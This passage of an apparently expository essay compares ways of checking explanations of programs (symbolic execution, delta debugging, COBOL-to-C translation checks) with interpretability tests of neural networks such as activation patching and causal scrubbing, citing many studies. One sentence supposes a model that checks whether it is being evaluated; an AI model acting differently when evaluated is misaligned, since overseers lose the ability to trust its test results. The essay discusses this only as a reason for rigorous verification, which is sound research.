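A constraint solver, software that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions, then finds an input for each path. It might return 4,000 and 1.5 for the first and 2,000 and 1.5 for the second. These tests reach both branches, even if the cap rarely applies in practice.

The tool can also run two programs on the same unknowns and use the solver to look for an input on which they differ. If the solver proves that no such input exists on a path, the programs agree on every input that follows that path, which a test can't establish. A substitute without the cap would return b × r on path 1, so its output would differ from the original's for every input on that path. Cadar and colleagues compared 67 utilities from one Unix toolkit with their equivalents in another. In one mismatch, a version of a file-comparison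 tool treated two different files as identical.

Random testing did much worse in their experiments. Running 44% more random tests raised average coverage by only 1%, and 11 of 15 programs showed no improvement. But in symbolic execution, the number of paths can multiply with every branch and loop, and solvers have trouble with some arithmetic, including products of unknowns such as b × r.

Once a test fails, delta debugging can shorten it. The method generalizes the shortening McKeeman's team did for C programs. Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, tried it on a crash in the Mozilla web browser. Their program removed parts of the input, reran the test and kept whatever still caused the crash. It reduced 95 user actions to 3, and 896 lines of a web page to 1, in 139 test runs. For a policy record with 200 fields, the same procedure could leave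 just the base rate and the risk factor, which would point an engineer towards the missing cap.

### Checking translations of COBOL

A machine translation of an old program is a substitute that is meant to match the original exactly. Entin, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *SEDCoT*, combined symbolic execution and delta debugging to check and repair translations from COBOL to C. Their system has four stages:

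1. A language model translates the program and fixes any compilation errors.
2. GnuCOBOL, an open-source compiler, converts the same program to C by fixed rules. The result is very hard to read but keeps the program's behaviour, so KLEE can analyse it and generate test inputs. The language model adds inputs of its own.
3. The original program runs on these inputs to supply the right answers. The model receives the cases that its translation fails and tries up to twice to repair it.
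4. Delta debugging shortens the inputs that still fail, and the model makes a final repair.

The shortening comes last because it can hide bugs. If "abc" and "ab" crash a program for different reasons, delta debugging may shorten "abc" to "ab" and hide the first bug.

The experiment used 319 programs from IBM's CodeNet collection, with a median length of 32 lines. For each program, Entin and colleagues created 500 separate test inputs by altering its sample input. They shuffled values, mixed data types, changed the spacing, or cut the input short and inserted other characters. The table gives the average share of these inputs on which the translation matched the original. UniTrans is an earlier method that repairs translations using only tests written by a language model.

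| Model | Plain translation | UniTrans | SEDCoT | SEDCoT, model-written tests only | SEDCoT, symbolic tests only | SEDCoT, no delta debugging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 28.7% | 51.6% | 57.9% | 48.8% | 60.1% | 47.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 39.3% | 44.0% | 71.8% | 54.7% | 66.3% | 58.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33.8% | 51.4% | 60.7% | 51.3% | 59.4% | 52.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 34.5% | 53.1% | 66.8% | 50.3% | 63.0% | 56.8% |

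The paper's headline gain of at least 12% over earlier methods is relative, and for Gemma 3 it is 6.3 percentage points. All four models are small or old by current standards, so the pass rates are a poor guide to how well AI translates COBOL now. The comparison between kinds of test is probably more likely to hold for newer models.

For every model, tests from symbolic execution led to better repairs than model-written tests did, even though the model-written tests reached slightly more of the branches (about 52% against 47%). An engineer who compared only branch coverage would therefore choose the weaker tests. Entin and colleagues attribute the better repairs to the extreme and malformed values that symbolic execution tends to produce, which reveal errors that ordinary values miss on the same branch.

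Without delta debugging, the pass rate fell by 9 to 13 points. The final prompt also included an instruction to handle input more robustly, so the shorter tests may not account for the whole difference.

With GPT-4o mini, the repairs made 65 faulty translations pass every test generated for them, but no translation by any model matched the original on all 500 separate inputs. Some of those inputs are so malformed that a real system might never receive them, but some of the errors would matter on ordinary data. In one program, a COBOL loop checks its stopping condition first and never runs, whereas the translated loop runs once.

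The experiment took its expected outputs from programs compiled with GnuCOBOL, not from a mainframe. One small program reads two texts and prints "foo" if they match. Given no input, it still prints "foo", because GnuCOBOL gives both variables matching starting values. The experiment counts this as correct, so a bank whose compiler behaves differently would need to collect its expected outputs using that compiler.

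Entin and colleagues also found no clear relationship between how readable a translation was and how many tests it passed, so clean code, like fluent prose, is not evidence of accuracy.

In *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration*, Ferenczi, Docherty and colleagues (2026) worked on a larger scale at American Express, testing Java translations of COBOL programs of up to 4,114 lines. They compared which paragraphs ran in each version, the sequence of calls to files, databases and other programs, and the final values of the variables. Six ways of searching for inputs stalled at nearly the same coverage. On the largest program, the search reached 110 of 142 paragraphs. An AI agent then made matching changes to both versions to force them to run code the search couldn't reach, which raised coverage to 135 paragraphs and 91.9% of branches.

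All 166 test runs on that program eventually matched, but only after earlier mismatches had led to repairs, so the perfect score is not an independent test of the repair process. Agreement on a forced path also does not show that real data could ever reach it. Ferenczi and colleagues point out that the comparison shows compatibility, not correctness, since a faithful translation reproduces the old program's bugs.

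Programs in different languages may not accept the same data. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2026) faced this problem when translating Go to Rust in *Validated Code Translation for Projects with External Libraries*. A language model wrote adapters to convert values between the two languages, and the researchers checked that a value converted across and back was unchanged. On average, about 96% of the functions in six projects then matched, but only on inputs from the projects' existing tests.

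*AgentModernize* takes the expected outputs for its tests from a behavioural specification rather than the old code, to avoid testing a translation against itself. That may suit a company that wants to correct old behaviour, but it would not work for checking an explanation. The specification is itself an explanation, so if it omits the cap, the tests will omit it too.

### Turning prose into a program

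All these methods need a substitute that can run. The sentence "the premium is the base rate multiplied by the risk factor" can't, so someone must first write it as code:

```
def premium(base_rate, risk_factor):
    return base_rate * risk_factor
```

This code fails on any policy above the cap. As in document testing, the failure is evidence against the sentence only if the code expresses that sentence accurately.

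Even a simple sentence leaves decisions to whoever writes the code. A base rate of 1,234.56 multiplied by a risk factor of 1.23 gives 1,518.5088. If PREMIUM has two decimal places, COBOL normally drops the remaining digits and stores 1,518.50, but a programmer might reasonably round to 1,518.51. The outputs then differ by a cent, although the sentence is arguably true. Accepting a false explanation is more dangerous than rejecting a true one. A language model that has seen the COBOL source might add the cap without being told to, and the false explanation would pass. Kang and colleagues hid the method's body from the model that wrote their tests, and the same precaution makes sense here.

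### Replacing attention heads with programs

Some interpretability researchers write explanations directly as code rather than prose. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) does this for attention heads. For each token, a head computes how much information to take from each token in the input. These weights form a matrix with one row per token, and each row adds up to 1. In the models where the researchers tested replacing heads with programs, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

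Hayes and colleagues recorded each head's matrices on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, and gave the language model Claude Sonnet 4 a summary of the strongest weights. Claude wrote a Python program that takes a sentence and predicts the whole matrix. The researchers then showed Claude the examples on which the program did best and worst and let it revise the program once, much as SEDCoT returns failing tests to its translator. The 1,664 final programs, one for each head in four models, cost about $150.

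The researchers scored a program by the overlap between the true matrix A and the predicted matrix P, summed over all pairs of tokens:

```
overlap = Σ min(A, P) / Σ max(A, P)
```

Suppose a token gives 0.7 of its attention to the first token and 0.3 to the second, and the program predicts 1 and 0. Adding the smaller of the two values for each token gives 0.7, and adding the larger gives 1.3. The overlap is therefore 0.7/1.3, or 54%, even though the program placed 70% of the attention correctly. An overlap of 69% corresponds to about 82% placed correctly.

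With the best available program for each head, mean overlap was 69% for GPT-2 small, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama 3.2 3B. The paper's appendix gives lower means for the first two, 61% and 67%. The programs were a much worse fit for BERT, an older model whose tokens can also attend to later ones.

For 96% of the heads in GPT-2 and 99.9% of those in TinyLlama, the best program was one that Claude had written for a different head. The programs written for the heads themselves scored only 46% and 28% on average, so the good scores depend heavily on searching a large library for a match. Many heads attend mainly to the first token, so one simple program can fit a large number of them. The best programs easily beat random and uniform attention, but no baseline always chose the first token, and one that did would have been harder to beat.

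Overlap compares only the attention patterns. To test whether the differences affect predictions, Hayes and colleagues replaced the heads' matrices with the programs' matrices in the running models and measured perplexity, which rises as predictions get worse. They replaced the best-matched heads first. Replacing 25% of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average.

### Comparing replacement with deletion

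A small rise in perplexity could mean that the programs reproduce what the heads do, or that the heads do so little that almost any harmless program would pass.

In one of two controls, Hayes and colleagues gave each head a program from the wrong category, for example a grammatical pattern in place of attention to the first token. Perplexity rose by more than 1,000% before 10% of the heads had been replaced. This control is easy to beat, because a wrong program sends misleading information through the model. The categories also overlapped more than the researchers had intended.

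The more revealing control deleted heads by setting their contributions to zero. In GPT-2 and Llama, deleting heads did more harm than replacing them with programs at every level tested, so the programs preserved something useful. In TinyLlama, the two did equal harm until about a quarter of the heads had been deleted or replaced. Hayes and colleagues think that the first heads in the sequence were mostly attention sinks, which direct attention to the first token and contribute little. For those heads, the replacement test can't distinguish a correct explanation from an empty one.

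The comparison with deletion suggests a simple measure of success, where cost means the rise in perplexity:

```
share restored = (cost of deletion − cost of replacement) / cost of deletion
```

If replacing a group of heads with programs raised perplexity by 16% and deleting them raised it by 80%, the programs would have restored 80% of what the heads contributed. They would have restored nothing if deletion also raised perplexity by only 16%. Engineers can check characterisation tests in a similar way, by deliberately breaking the original code. If the tests still pass after an engineer deletes the cap, passing them is no evidence that a substitute handles the cap correctly.

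The control also weakens the paper's evidence from six question-answering benchmarks. Replacing 30% to 40% of the heads caused no significant drop in accuracy, and Hayes and colleagues conclude that the programs capture almost the full function of that many heads. But deleting heads gave nearly the same accuracy until about half of them were gone in GPT-2 and a third in TinyLlama. Each benchmark had only 200 questions, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and small losses would be hard to detect.

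Deletion is also an imperfect reference point. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues that if removing a head makes a model worse, the head must have been contributing. But a head whose removal does no harm may also have been contributing, since other heads may compensate for its loss.

Researchers must also choose a replacement for the removed component, such as zero, its average output or its output on a different text. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), this choice changed the result by at most seven points when researchers removed the components that a prediction seemed to need. When they kept only those components and replaced everything else, 33% of predictions stayed the same with zeros but only 3% with outputs from other texts. Hayes and colleagues used zeros, and other replacements might change the size of the programs' advantage.

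### A pass mark without exact equality

No attention program meets the standard set for the premium program, which is to produce the same output as the original on every input. Setting a workable pass mark for a network requires measuring both the intact model and the model without the component, then deciding how much of the gap between them a substitute must close.

The result also determines how far a reader can trust the program as an explanation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that an explanation drawn from a substitute model primarily explains the substitute, and applies to the original only if the substitute is faithful. A reader can completely understand a Python program that restores 80% of a group's contribution, but the remaining 20% could come from behaviour that the program leaves out.

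Averages can hide rare behaviour. Hayes and colleagues note that many heads in Llama attend mostly to the first token but occasionally do something else. Suppose a head attends only to the first token in 95% of rows and only to some other token in the remaining 5%. A program that always chooses the first token would have an overlap of about 90% with the head, yet it would miss the rows that distinguish this head from an ordinary attention sink.

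Symbolic execution could find such an exception in COBOL by following an IF statement. An attention head has no IF statements, so researchers have to search for sentences on which the head and the program disagree most. Delta debugging could in principle then shorten those sentences, because it needs only a test it can rerun and a rule for deciding whether the disagreement remains.

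## Changing internal states to test a claimed mechanism

Bubble sort and counting sort both put a list of whole numbers in order. Bubble sort goes through the list repeatedly, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. Counting sort tallies how often each number occurs, then writes the numbers out from smallest to largest. Their outputs are identical, so comparing them can't reveal which algorithm is running. An engineer can find out by pausing the program and changing a tally, which only counting sort keeps. If the engineer pauses after counting sort has tallied the list 3, 1, 2 and raises the tally for 2 from one to two, the program returns 1, 2, 2, 3.

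A migration usually has to preserve the code's behaviour, so a bank that replaces a slow sorting routine with a faster one wouldn't treat the new method as an error. In interpretability, the whole claim is often about the method. If a researcher writes that a network sorts by counting when it sorts by swapping neighbouring items, the explanation is wrong however well it predicts the outputs, so testing it requires intervening on the network's internal states.

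### Activation patching and interchange interventions

Activation patching replaces part of a network's internal state with the state from another input. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, use a much-studied task for GPT-2, in which the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" should continue with "Mary". To test whether an attention head helps the model pick that name, a researcher can take three steps:

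1. Run the model on a similar prompt with three unrelated names, such as Gary, Nora and Naomi, and save the head's activation.
2. Run the model on the original prompt, but overwrite the head's activation with the saved one.
3. Measure how far the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" has changed.

If the preference shrinks, the head was carrying information that the answer depends on. Researchers also patch in the opposite direction, inserting the head's original activation into a run with the unrelated names. If "Mary" becomes the preferred answer, the head's information is enough to restore that preference.

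Patching shows that a component matters, but an explanation usually also says what the component represents. An interchange intervention tests this by making the same change in the network and in the explanation. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, illustrate it with a task about four shapes arranged in two pairs. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or if neither does. A proposed explanation is this short algorithm:

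```
left   = (shape 1 is the same as shape 2)
right  = (shape 3 is the same as shape 4)
answer = (left is the same as right)
```

The explanation also has to state where the network stores each value, for example that four particular neurons hold "left" and four others hold "right". In one input (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square), the left pair matches and the right pair doesn't, so the answer is false. In a second input (square, pentagon, triangle, triangle), the right pair matches. The researcher runs the network on the first input again, but replaces the activations of the four "right" neurons with those from the second input. The same swap in the algorithm makes "right" true and changes the answer to true. If the network's answer also becomes true, the explanation passes this test.

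Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. Ordinary output testing is the special case in which both inputs are the same, so the swap changes nothing. With three possible shapes there are 81 inputs, and replacing both intermediate values with ones from two other inputs gives 81 × 81 × 81, or 531,441, combinations. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand that agrees with the algorithm on all of them. A network that had memorised the 81 answers would also pass every output test, but there would be no reason to expect it to respond correctly to the swaps.

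A trained network is harder to test because its weights don't indicate where the two values might be. Geiger's team found them by searching for a rotation of the activations that made the swaps work. Someone still has to propose the algorithm, and Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that researchers who test the wrong hypotheses may miss the actual structure.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

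*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports a swap of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It could have reached this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or memorised it from a similar sentence.

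To form a hypothesis, the researchers trained a replacement model in which 30 million features stand in for the original's neurons. They then traced which features influenced which others on this prompt. The resulting attribution graph contained groups of features they labelled "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The graph describes the replacement model, so they tested it by changing activations in Haiku itself.

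Suppressing the "Dallas" group weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "say a capital". The model then output other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" group weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. These results match the two-step account, in which the model identifies the state and the request for a capital separately.

For the swap, the researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified the features for California. They then went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". When they tried other places, those that were not US states sometimes needed a stronger intervention, possibly because their features fit less naturally into this computation.

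The suppression tests count against a simpler possible explanation of the Sacramento result, that the California features make "Sacramento" more likely in any sentence. When the researchers suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital, so the features for the U.S. state were not enough on their own to produce the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut operating alongside the two steps, so "the model first works out that Dallas is in Texas" is true but incomplete. They report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes. The method also guarantees some of the measured effects, because it holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer. For that reason they give most weight to changes in the model's answer.

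That answer also gives some protection against a misleading replacement model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* notes that the manipulated features belong to the replacement model, but "Sacramento" comes from the original model, Haiku. If the replacement had misdescribed Haiku, the predicted change would probably not have appeared.

### Interventions on explained neurons

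In 2023, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* applied both observation and intervention to GPT-4's explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL. The researchers drew 300 neurons at random from those whose explanations had scored at least 0.8 in OpenAI's simulation test. (They count about 1,700 such neurons, more than OpenAI's own figure of just over 1,000.)

For the observational test, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each explanation and put each one in a sentence. They also searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether those passages fitted the explanation. The neurons fired on 64% of the text that fitted their explanations (the precision), and only 50% of the text that made them fire fitted the explanations (the recall). The F1 score, which combines the two, averaged 0.56, compared with 0 for explanations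 paired with random neurons. For example, a neuron described as responding to days of the week fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia.

Higher scores in OpenAI's test did not go with better results here (the correlation was −0.1). All 300 neurons had scored at least 0.8, so the scores varied little. Still, the result shows that a score above 0.8 guaranteed little. OpenAI's test used only ten passages per neuron, five that activated it strongly and five chosen at random, so it could easily miss that an explanation was too broad.

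The intervention test checked whether the model uses the neurons as the explanations suggest. Suppose a neuron's explanation is "years", and the model completes "The year after 2000 is" with 2001. A researcher saves the neuron's activation from that run and inserts it while the model processes "The year after 2023 is". If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001.

A single neuron is unlikely to represent a whole year, so the researchers also swapped groups of neurons with similar explanations. They chose concepts such as numbers, verbs and locations, which covered about 80,000 neurons, and built tasks that depended on these concepts. One task was to put a verb into the past tense, and another was to name a country's capital. They swapped the neurons ranked highest for the concept based on GPT-4's explanations, and compared the effect with swapping two other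 groups: randomly selected neurons, and neurons selected without written explanations because their activations correlated with the relevant words.

On most tasks, the neurons picked by explanation did about as well as random ones. Those for numerical expressions did better than random, but much worse than neurons picked by correlation. The test could detect an effect, since the 20% of first-layer neurons with the highest correlation accounted for 80% of the causal effect. That 20% was still hundreds of neurons, and the researchers found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's answer in the predicted way.

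These explanations came from an early version of the method, and newer ones are much better at predicting when a neuron fires. But the 95% accuracy that Tigges and colleagues reported in 2026 comes from an observational test, so it doesn't show whether the model uses those neurons as described. The 2023 researchers suggested writing explanations in a programming language and applying them to groups of neurons. Hayes and colleagues have since done the first, writing programs to explain attention heads.

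Attribution scores for features may also poorly predict what happens when the features are changed. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, used film reviews to study features from a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-2 Small. They trained a small classifier to judge a review's sentiment from the features, and used three standard attribution methods to estimate how much each feature contributed. The methods' rankings correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80. The researchers then strengthened each feature inside GPT-2 and measured the change in the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful". The rankings correlated with the size of this change at only 0.20 to 0.28, and did not significantly predict its direction.

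Part of the mismatch is expected, because the attribution methods explained the classifier while the interventions measured GPT-2's next-word preference. Even so, agreement among the three methods was poor evidence that any of them was right, much as agreement among language models is weak evidence that a COBOL summary is correct.

### Causal scrubbing

A claim about a mechanism usually has several parts, and testing them one at a time can miss how they depend on each other. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a way to test the whole claim at once. Redwood wanted an equivalent of property-based testing, in which a programmer states a rule that a program should obey and software tries many inputs to find one that breaks the rule.

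Suppose a network takes three numbers and decides whether the first or the second is greater than 3. According to the hypothesis, part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines their results, and part C doesn't matter. Causal scrubbing then works as follows:

1. Choose an input at random, such as (5, 6, 7).
2. For each part that the hypothesis says matters, find another input on which it should represent the same thing. For part A, (8, 0, 4) will do, because its first number is also greater than 3. Use A's activation from that input.
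3. For each part that supposedly doesn't matter, such as C, use its activation from any random input.
4. Apply the same rule to the parts that feed into these, working back from the output to the input.
5. Repeat for many inputs and measure how well the network still performs.

An interchange intervention changes an internal state to test whether the answer changes as predicted. Causal scrubbing makes only changes that should be harmless if the hypothesis is correct, and as many of them as possible. If performance falls, the hypothesis is incomplete or inaccurate.

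Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that classifies sequences of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. On their scale, 100% is the network's normal performance and 0% is its performance when the correct answers are shuffled. The basic hypothesis was that three attention heads pass the important information to the output, two of them checking the number of brackets and one checking the nesting. The score was 88% when they added an account of how the two counting heads work, 84% when they instead added an account of the nesting head, and 72% when they added both.

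The scores fell because a more specific hypothesis permits more replacements. A hypothesis that every detail of the network matters would permit almost no replacements and score close to 100%, without explaining anything. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how specific the hypothesis is.

The team also examined induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence it has seen before. If "A" was followed by "B" earlier in a text, these heads make "B" more likely after the next "A". The usual simple account recovered only 35% of performance in a two-layer model. The researchers raised this to 86% by revising the account, including by letting the heads compare three consecutive tokens instead of one.

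A hypothesis can score well under causal scrubbing and still be wrong. If two properties always occur together in the test data, causal scrubbing can't show which one the network detects. It can also overrate a hypothesis that omits a component that suppresses another, because removing the suppression improves performance on inputs where it does harm.

Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of causal scrubbing, later commented that the method's main contribution was negative. Its results helped persuade the team to abandon interpretability a few months later, and he doubts that anyone has produced a very faithful explanation of a network beyond toy examples. Another commenter replied that explanations of small networks that do modular arithmetic had held up well under causal scrubbing. The disagreement is partly about how much unexplained performance to accept, which researchers using the method must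 decide for themselves.

### Scores that depend on the replacement

Researchers often test a circuit by keeping its components and replacing everything else in the network. Miller and colleagues examined this procedure for a published circuit that is supposed to choose "Mary" in GPT-2. They expressed the result as a percentage of the full model's preference:

```
score = 100% × (preference with only the circuit intact) / (preference of the full model)
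```

The preference is the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". The original researchers had obtained 87% by replacing each component outside the circuit with its average activation on sentences with other names. Miller and colleagues kept the circuit the same and varied the method. Replacing individual connections instead of whole components raised the score substantially. Using activations from single sentences instead of averages lowered it, as did making replacements at every position in the sentence. Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%.

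The result also depended on whether averaging came before or after dividing the circuit's preference by the full model's. Suppose the full model's preference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 100%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. When the full model's preference is close to zero, the percentage for a single prompt can be very large, and some prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matched the model fairly well on average but not on many individual sentences.

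Some of these choices change what is being tested as well as the score. In a tiny transformer built to report what share of the preceding characters are "x", one connection carries only information about each character's position. If a researcher replaces the connection's activation with one from another input of the same length, nothing changes, because the positional information is identical, so the connection doesn't seem to belong to the circuit. If the researcher replaces it with zeros, the network fails. Both results are correct, because only the second test requires the circuit to supply the positional information itself. Miller and colleagues conclude that a circuit is well defined only together with the method used to test it.

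A circuit can also score highly while containing unnecessary parts. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) applied statistical tests to published circuits. For two of them, removing 20% of the connections barely affected how well the circuit approximated the model.

### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Suppose researchers settle on one testing method and a circuit passes perfectly. Another circuit may pass as well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such cases in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One of the networks had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Simpler logical steps can produce this result in several ways, including these two:

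```
(A or B) and not (A and B)
(A and not B) or (B and not A)
```

The researchers found 85 circuits that each reproduced the network's answers perfectly on their own. Each circuit had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logical steps, for a total of 45,543 explanations. The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting from only two candidate algorithms and looking for them in the network. They found 159 ways of matching an algorithm to neurons that passed every interchange intervention, with at least one for each algorithm.

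Different explanations of the same system can be compatible. Geiger and colleagues show that a description of bubble sort can leave out the individual comparisons, keep only the list after each pass, and still be accurate. The explanations that Méloux and colleagues counted do conflict, because they cover the same behaviour at the same level of detail but involve different intermediate steps, or put the same steps in different neurons.

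"Exclusive or" may be too simple a test, because it has only four possible inputs, apart from the small random noise that the researchers added. So few cases can't rule out many explanations, and a richer task might leave fewer. This has some support, since networks trained on several logical tasks at once had fewer valid explanations, up to about four tasks. But the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. In a bigger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the final layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Nobody can run the same exhaustive search on a large language model, so we don't know how serious the problem is there.

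How much it matters whether an explanation is unique depends on its use. Someone who wants to change a model's answer can use any explanation that correctly predicts what a change will do, and there may be several. Uniqueness matters more for a safety claim that a model does not take some step, such as checking whether it is being evaluated. Even if an explanation without that step passes every test, another that includes it might pass the same tests.

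Comparing circuits between two models requires further choices. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers with about 416 million parameters to predict the next step of simple proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. They compared an ordinary model with one in which training had forced 75% of the weights to zero. They listed the ten most active attention heads in each model's circuit, then divided the number of heads on both lists by the number on at least one. The overlap was 0.666, or about eight shared heads out of ten. This looks like good evidence that the two models solve the task with the same heads.

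But many heads had equal scores, and the software broke ties by taking heads in numerical order, so the two lists tended to include the same low-numbered heads. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, without changing the models or their circuits, the overlap fell to 0.028, or roughly one shared head in every two comparisons. A separate comparison of connections gave an overlap of 0.163, close to the 0.155 expected by chance.

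Other findings from the same study were more reliable. Some components appeared in the circuits for proofs that combine several rules but not in those for the individual rules. Removing these components from the model with fewer weights reduced its accuracy on combined proofs from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the individual rules stayed at 99.5% or higher. This result comes from a direct intervention and doesn't depend on how researchers rank the heads. Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers report how they extracted and compared circuits, including how they broke ties and how much overlap to expect by chance.

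### When two models share an interpretation

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) partly addresses the problem of multiple explanations. It asks whether two models work in the same way, without requiring anyone to state how they work. It defines two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other.

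Nobody can list every such model, so they estimate the answer. They make variants of the first model by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave its mechanism unchanged. They then check whether each variant's internal activations are closer to the first model's or the second's, and repeat the procedure starting from the second model. A variant should nearly always be closer to the model it was made from if the two models work differently, but only about half the time if they work in the same way. The final score, called congruity, is close to 0 in the first case and close to 1 in the second.

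Sun and Toneva's test case closely resembles the two sorting programs. The task is to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They designed six algorithms for it. Four sort the list and check the result, and two count the numbers to look for duplicates. They built 100 networks for each algorithm, all at least 96% accurate, so accuracy could hardly distinguish them. Networks that shared an algorithm had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms but only 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms.

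They then applied the method to GPT-2 and Pythia models choosing "Mary". Earlier research had found that the two families use different circuits for this task. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If the method proves reliable, researchers could study a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one that works the same way.

The method doesn't remove the earlier difficulties, because it needs a circuit to begin with. If 85 circuits reproduce a network perfectly, both the components "outside the circuit" and the variants depend on which one the researcher chose. High congruity also can't show that a written explanation is true, since two models may share a mechanism that everyone has misdescribed.

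### Altering a program while it runs

Software engineers also change the state of running systems. In fault injection, they corrupt a value in memory or make a disk read fail, then check whether the program recovers. This usually tests how robust the program is, not whether someone has described it correctly.

Andreas Zeller's work on cause-effect chains is much closer to activation patching. In 2002 he applied delta debugging to a program's memory. He paused a failing run and a similar successful run at the same point and compared their variables. He then copied some values from the failing run into the successful one and let it continue. If that run then failed, the copied values were enough to cause the failure, and he could narrow them down. Repeating this at several points produced a chain of causes. In one C compiler crash, the chain began with the addition of 1.0 in the program being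 compiled. This created an addition operator in the compiler's internal representation, which led to a loop in a structure that should have had none, and the compiler crashed.

Document testing and LegacyCodeBench evaluate machine-written explanations of code only by the program's results. Ferenczi and colleagues altered programs, but only to compare an old program with its translation. The use of Zeller's method described below is therefore based on reasoning rather than an experiment.

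Suppose a language model writes that the insurer's program multiplies the base rate by the risk factor, stores the product in PREMIUM and then caps it at 5,000. An engineer could test this with an interchange intervention:

1. Run a policy with a base rate of 4,000 and a risk factor of 1.5, pausing just after the multiplication. PREMIUM is 6,000.
2. Run a policy with a base rate of 2,000 and the same risk factor, and pause at the same point. PREMIUM is 3,000. Overwrite it with 6,000.
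3. Let the program finish.

The explanation predicts 5,000, and that is what the program returns. An explanation without the cap predicts 6,000 and fails.

The same test can detect a program that gives identical outputs by looking up each finished premium in a table. If the engineer overwrites the looked-up value with 6,000, the program returns 6,000 because it doesn't apply a cap afterwards. The claim that the program multiplies and then applies a cap therefore fails the test, even though it predicts every premium correctly.

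An engineer could save time by typing 6,000 into PREMIUM without running the first policy. This would reveal the cap even if only one policy in a million reached it, but it could also create a state that never occurs in practice. For example, if another program rejects every policy with a base rate above 3,000 or a risk factor above 1.5, no real premium reaches the cap. Copying a value from a real run avoids this problem. Redwood Research similarly prefers using activations from other inputs to using zeros, because zeros can put a network into a state it would never normally enter.

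In COBOL, a REDEFINES clause lets two variables share the same storage, so overwriting one also changes the other. An engineer who didn't notice this might mistake a side effect of the test for an error in the explanation. A researcher could make the same mistake when changing a neuron that has several functions.

For a program as short as this one, reading the source is quicker than intervening. The method would be more useful when the rule could be in any of several large programs. To check whether a second program applies the cap overnight, an engineer could write 6,000 into a test copy of the premium file after the first program finishes, then run the second. If the file then contains 5,000, the second program applies the cap, and it was correct to leave the cap out of a summary of the first.

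## Proving agreement for every input in a stated domain

A test or an intervention covers only the inputs it tries. Symbolic execution can prove that two programs agree on every input that follows one path, and equivalence checking extends this to every input in a stated domain. An engineer gives both programs the same symbolic input and uses a solver to search the domain for a value that makes their outputs differ. If the solver proves that none exists, the programs agree throughout the domain.

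### The premium program as a question for a solver

For the insurer's program and the explanation that omits the cap, the question is:

```
original    = 5000 if b × r > 5000, otherwise b × r
explanation = b × r

find b between 0 and 99,999.99 and r between 0 and 9.99
such that original ≠ explanation
```

The solver might return a base rate of 3,000 and a risk factor of 2, for which the original gives 5,000 and the explanation gives 6,000. Random testing would usually find this error too.

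Once the engineer has added the cap to the explanation, the solver can prove that no difference remains between the two versions. If the product b × r is above 5,000, both return 5,000, and otherwise both return the product. The solver doesn't have to multiply, because the same product appears in both versions and can be treated as a single unknown.

The result depends on the domain. If another program rejected high base rates and risk factors so that every product stayed below the cap, the solver would prove that the explanation without the cap agrees with the original code. The proof would be correct, but it would stop applying if the company later accepted higher base rates.

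The proof also depends on how the engineer represents the arithmetic. A solver that works with exact numbers would miss the one-cent differences between dropping extra decimal places and rounding them.

### Why loops are the main difficulty

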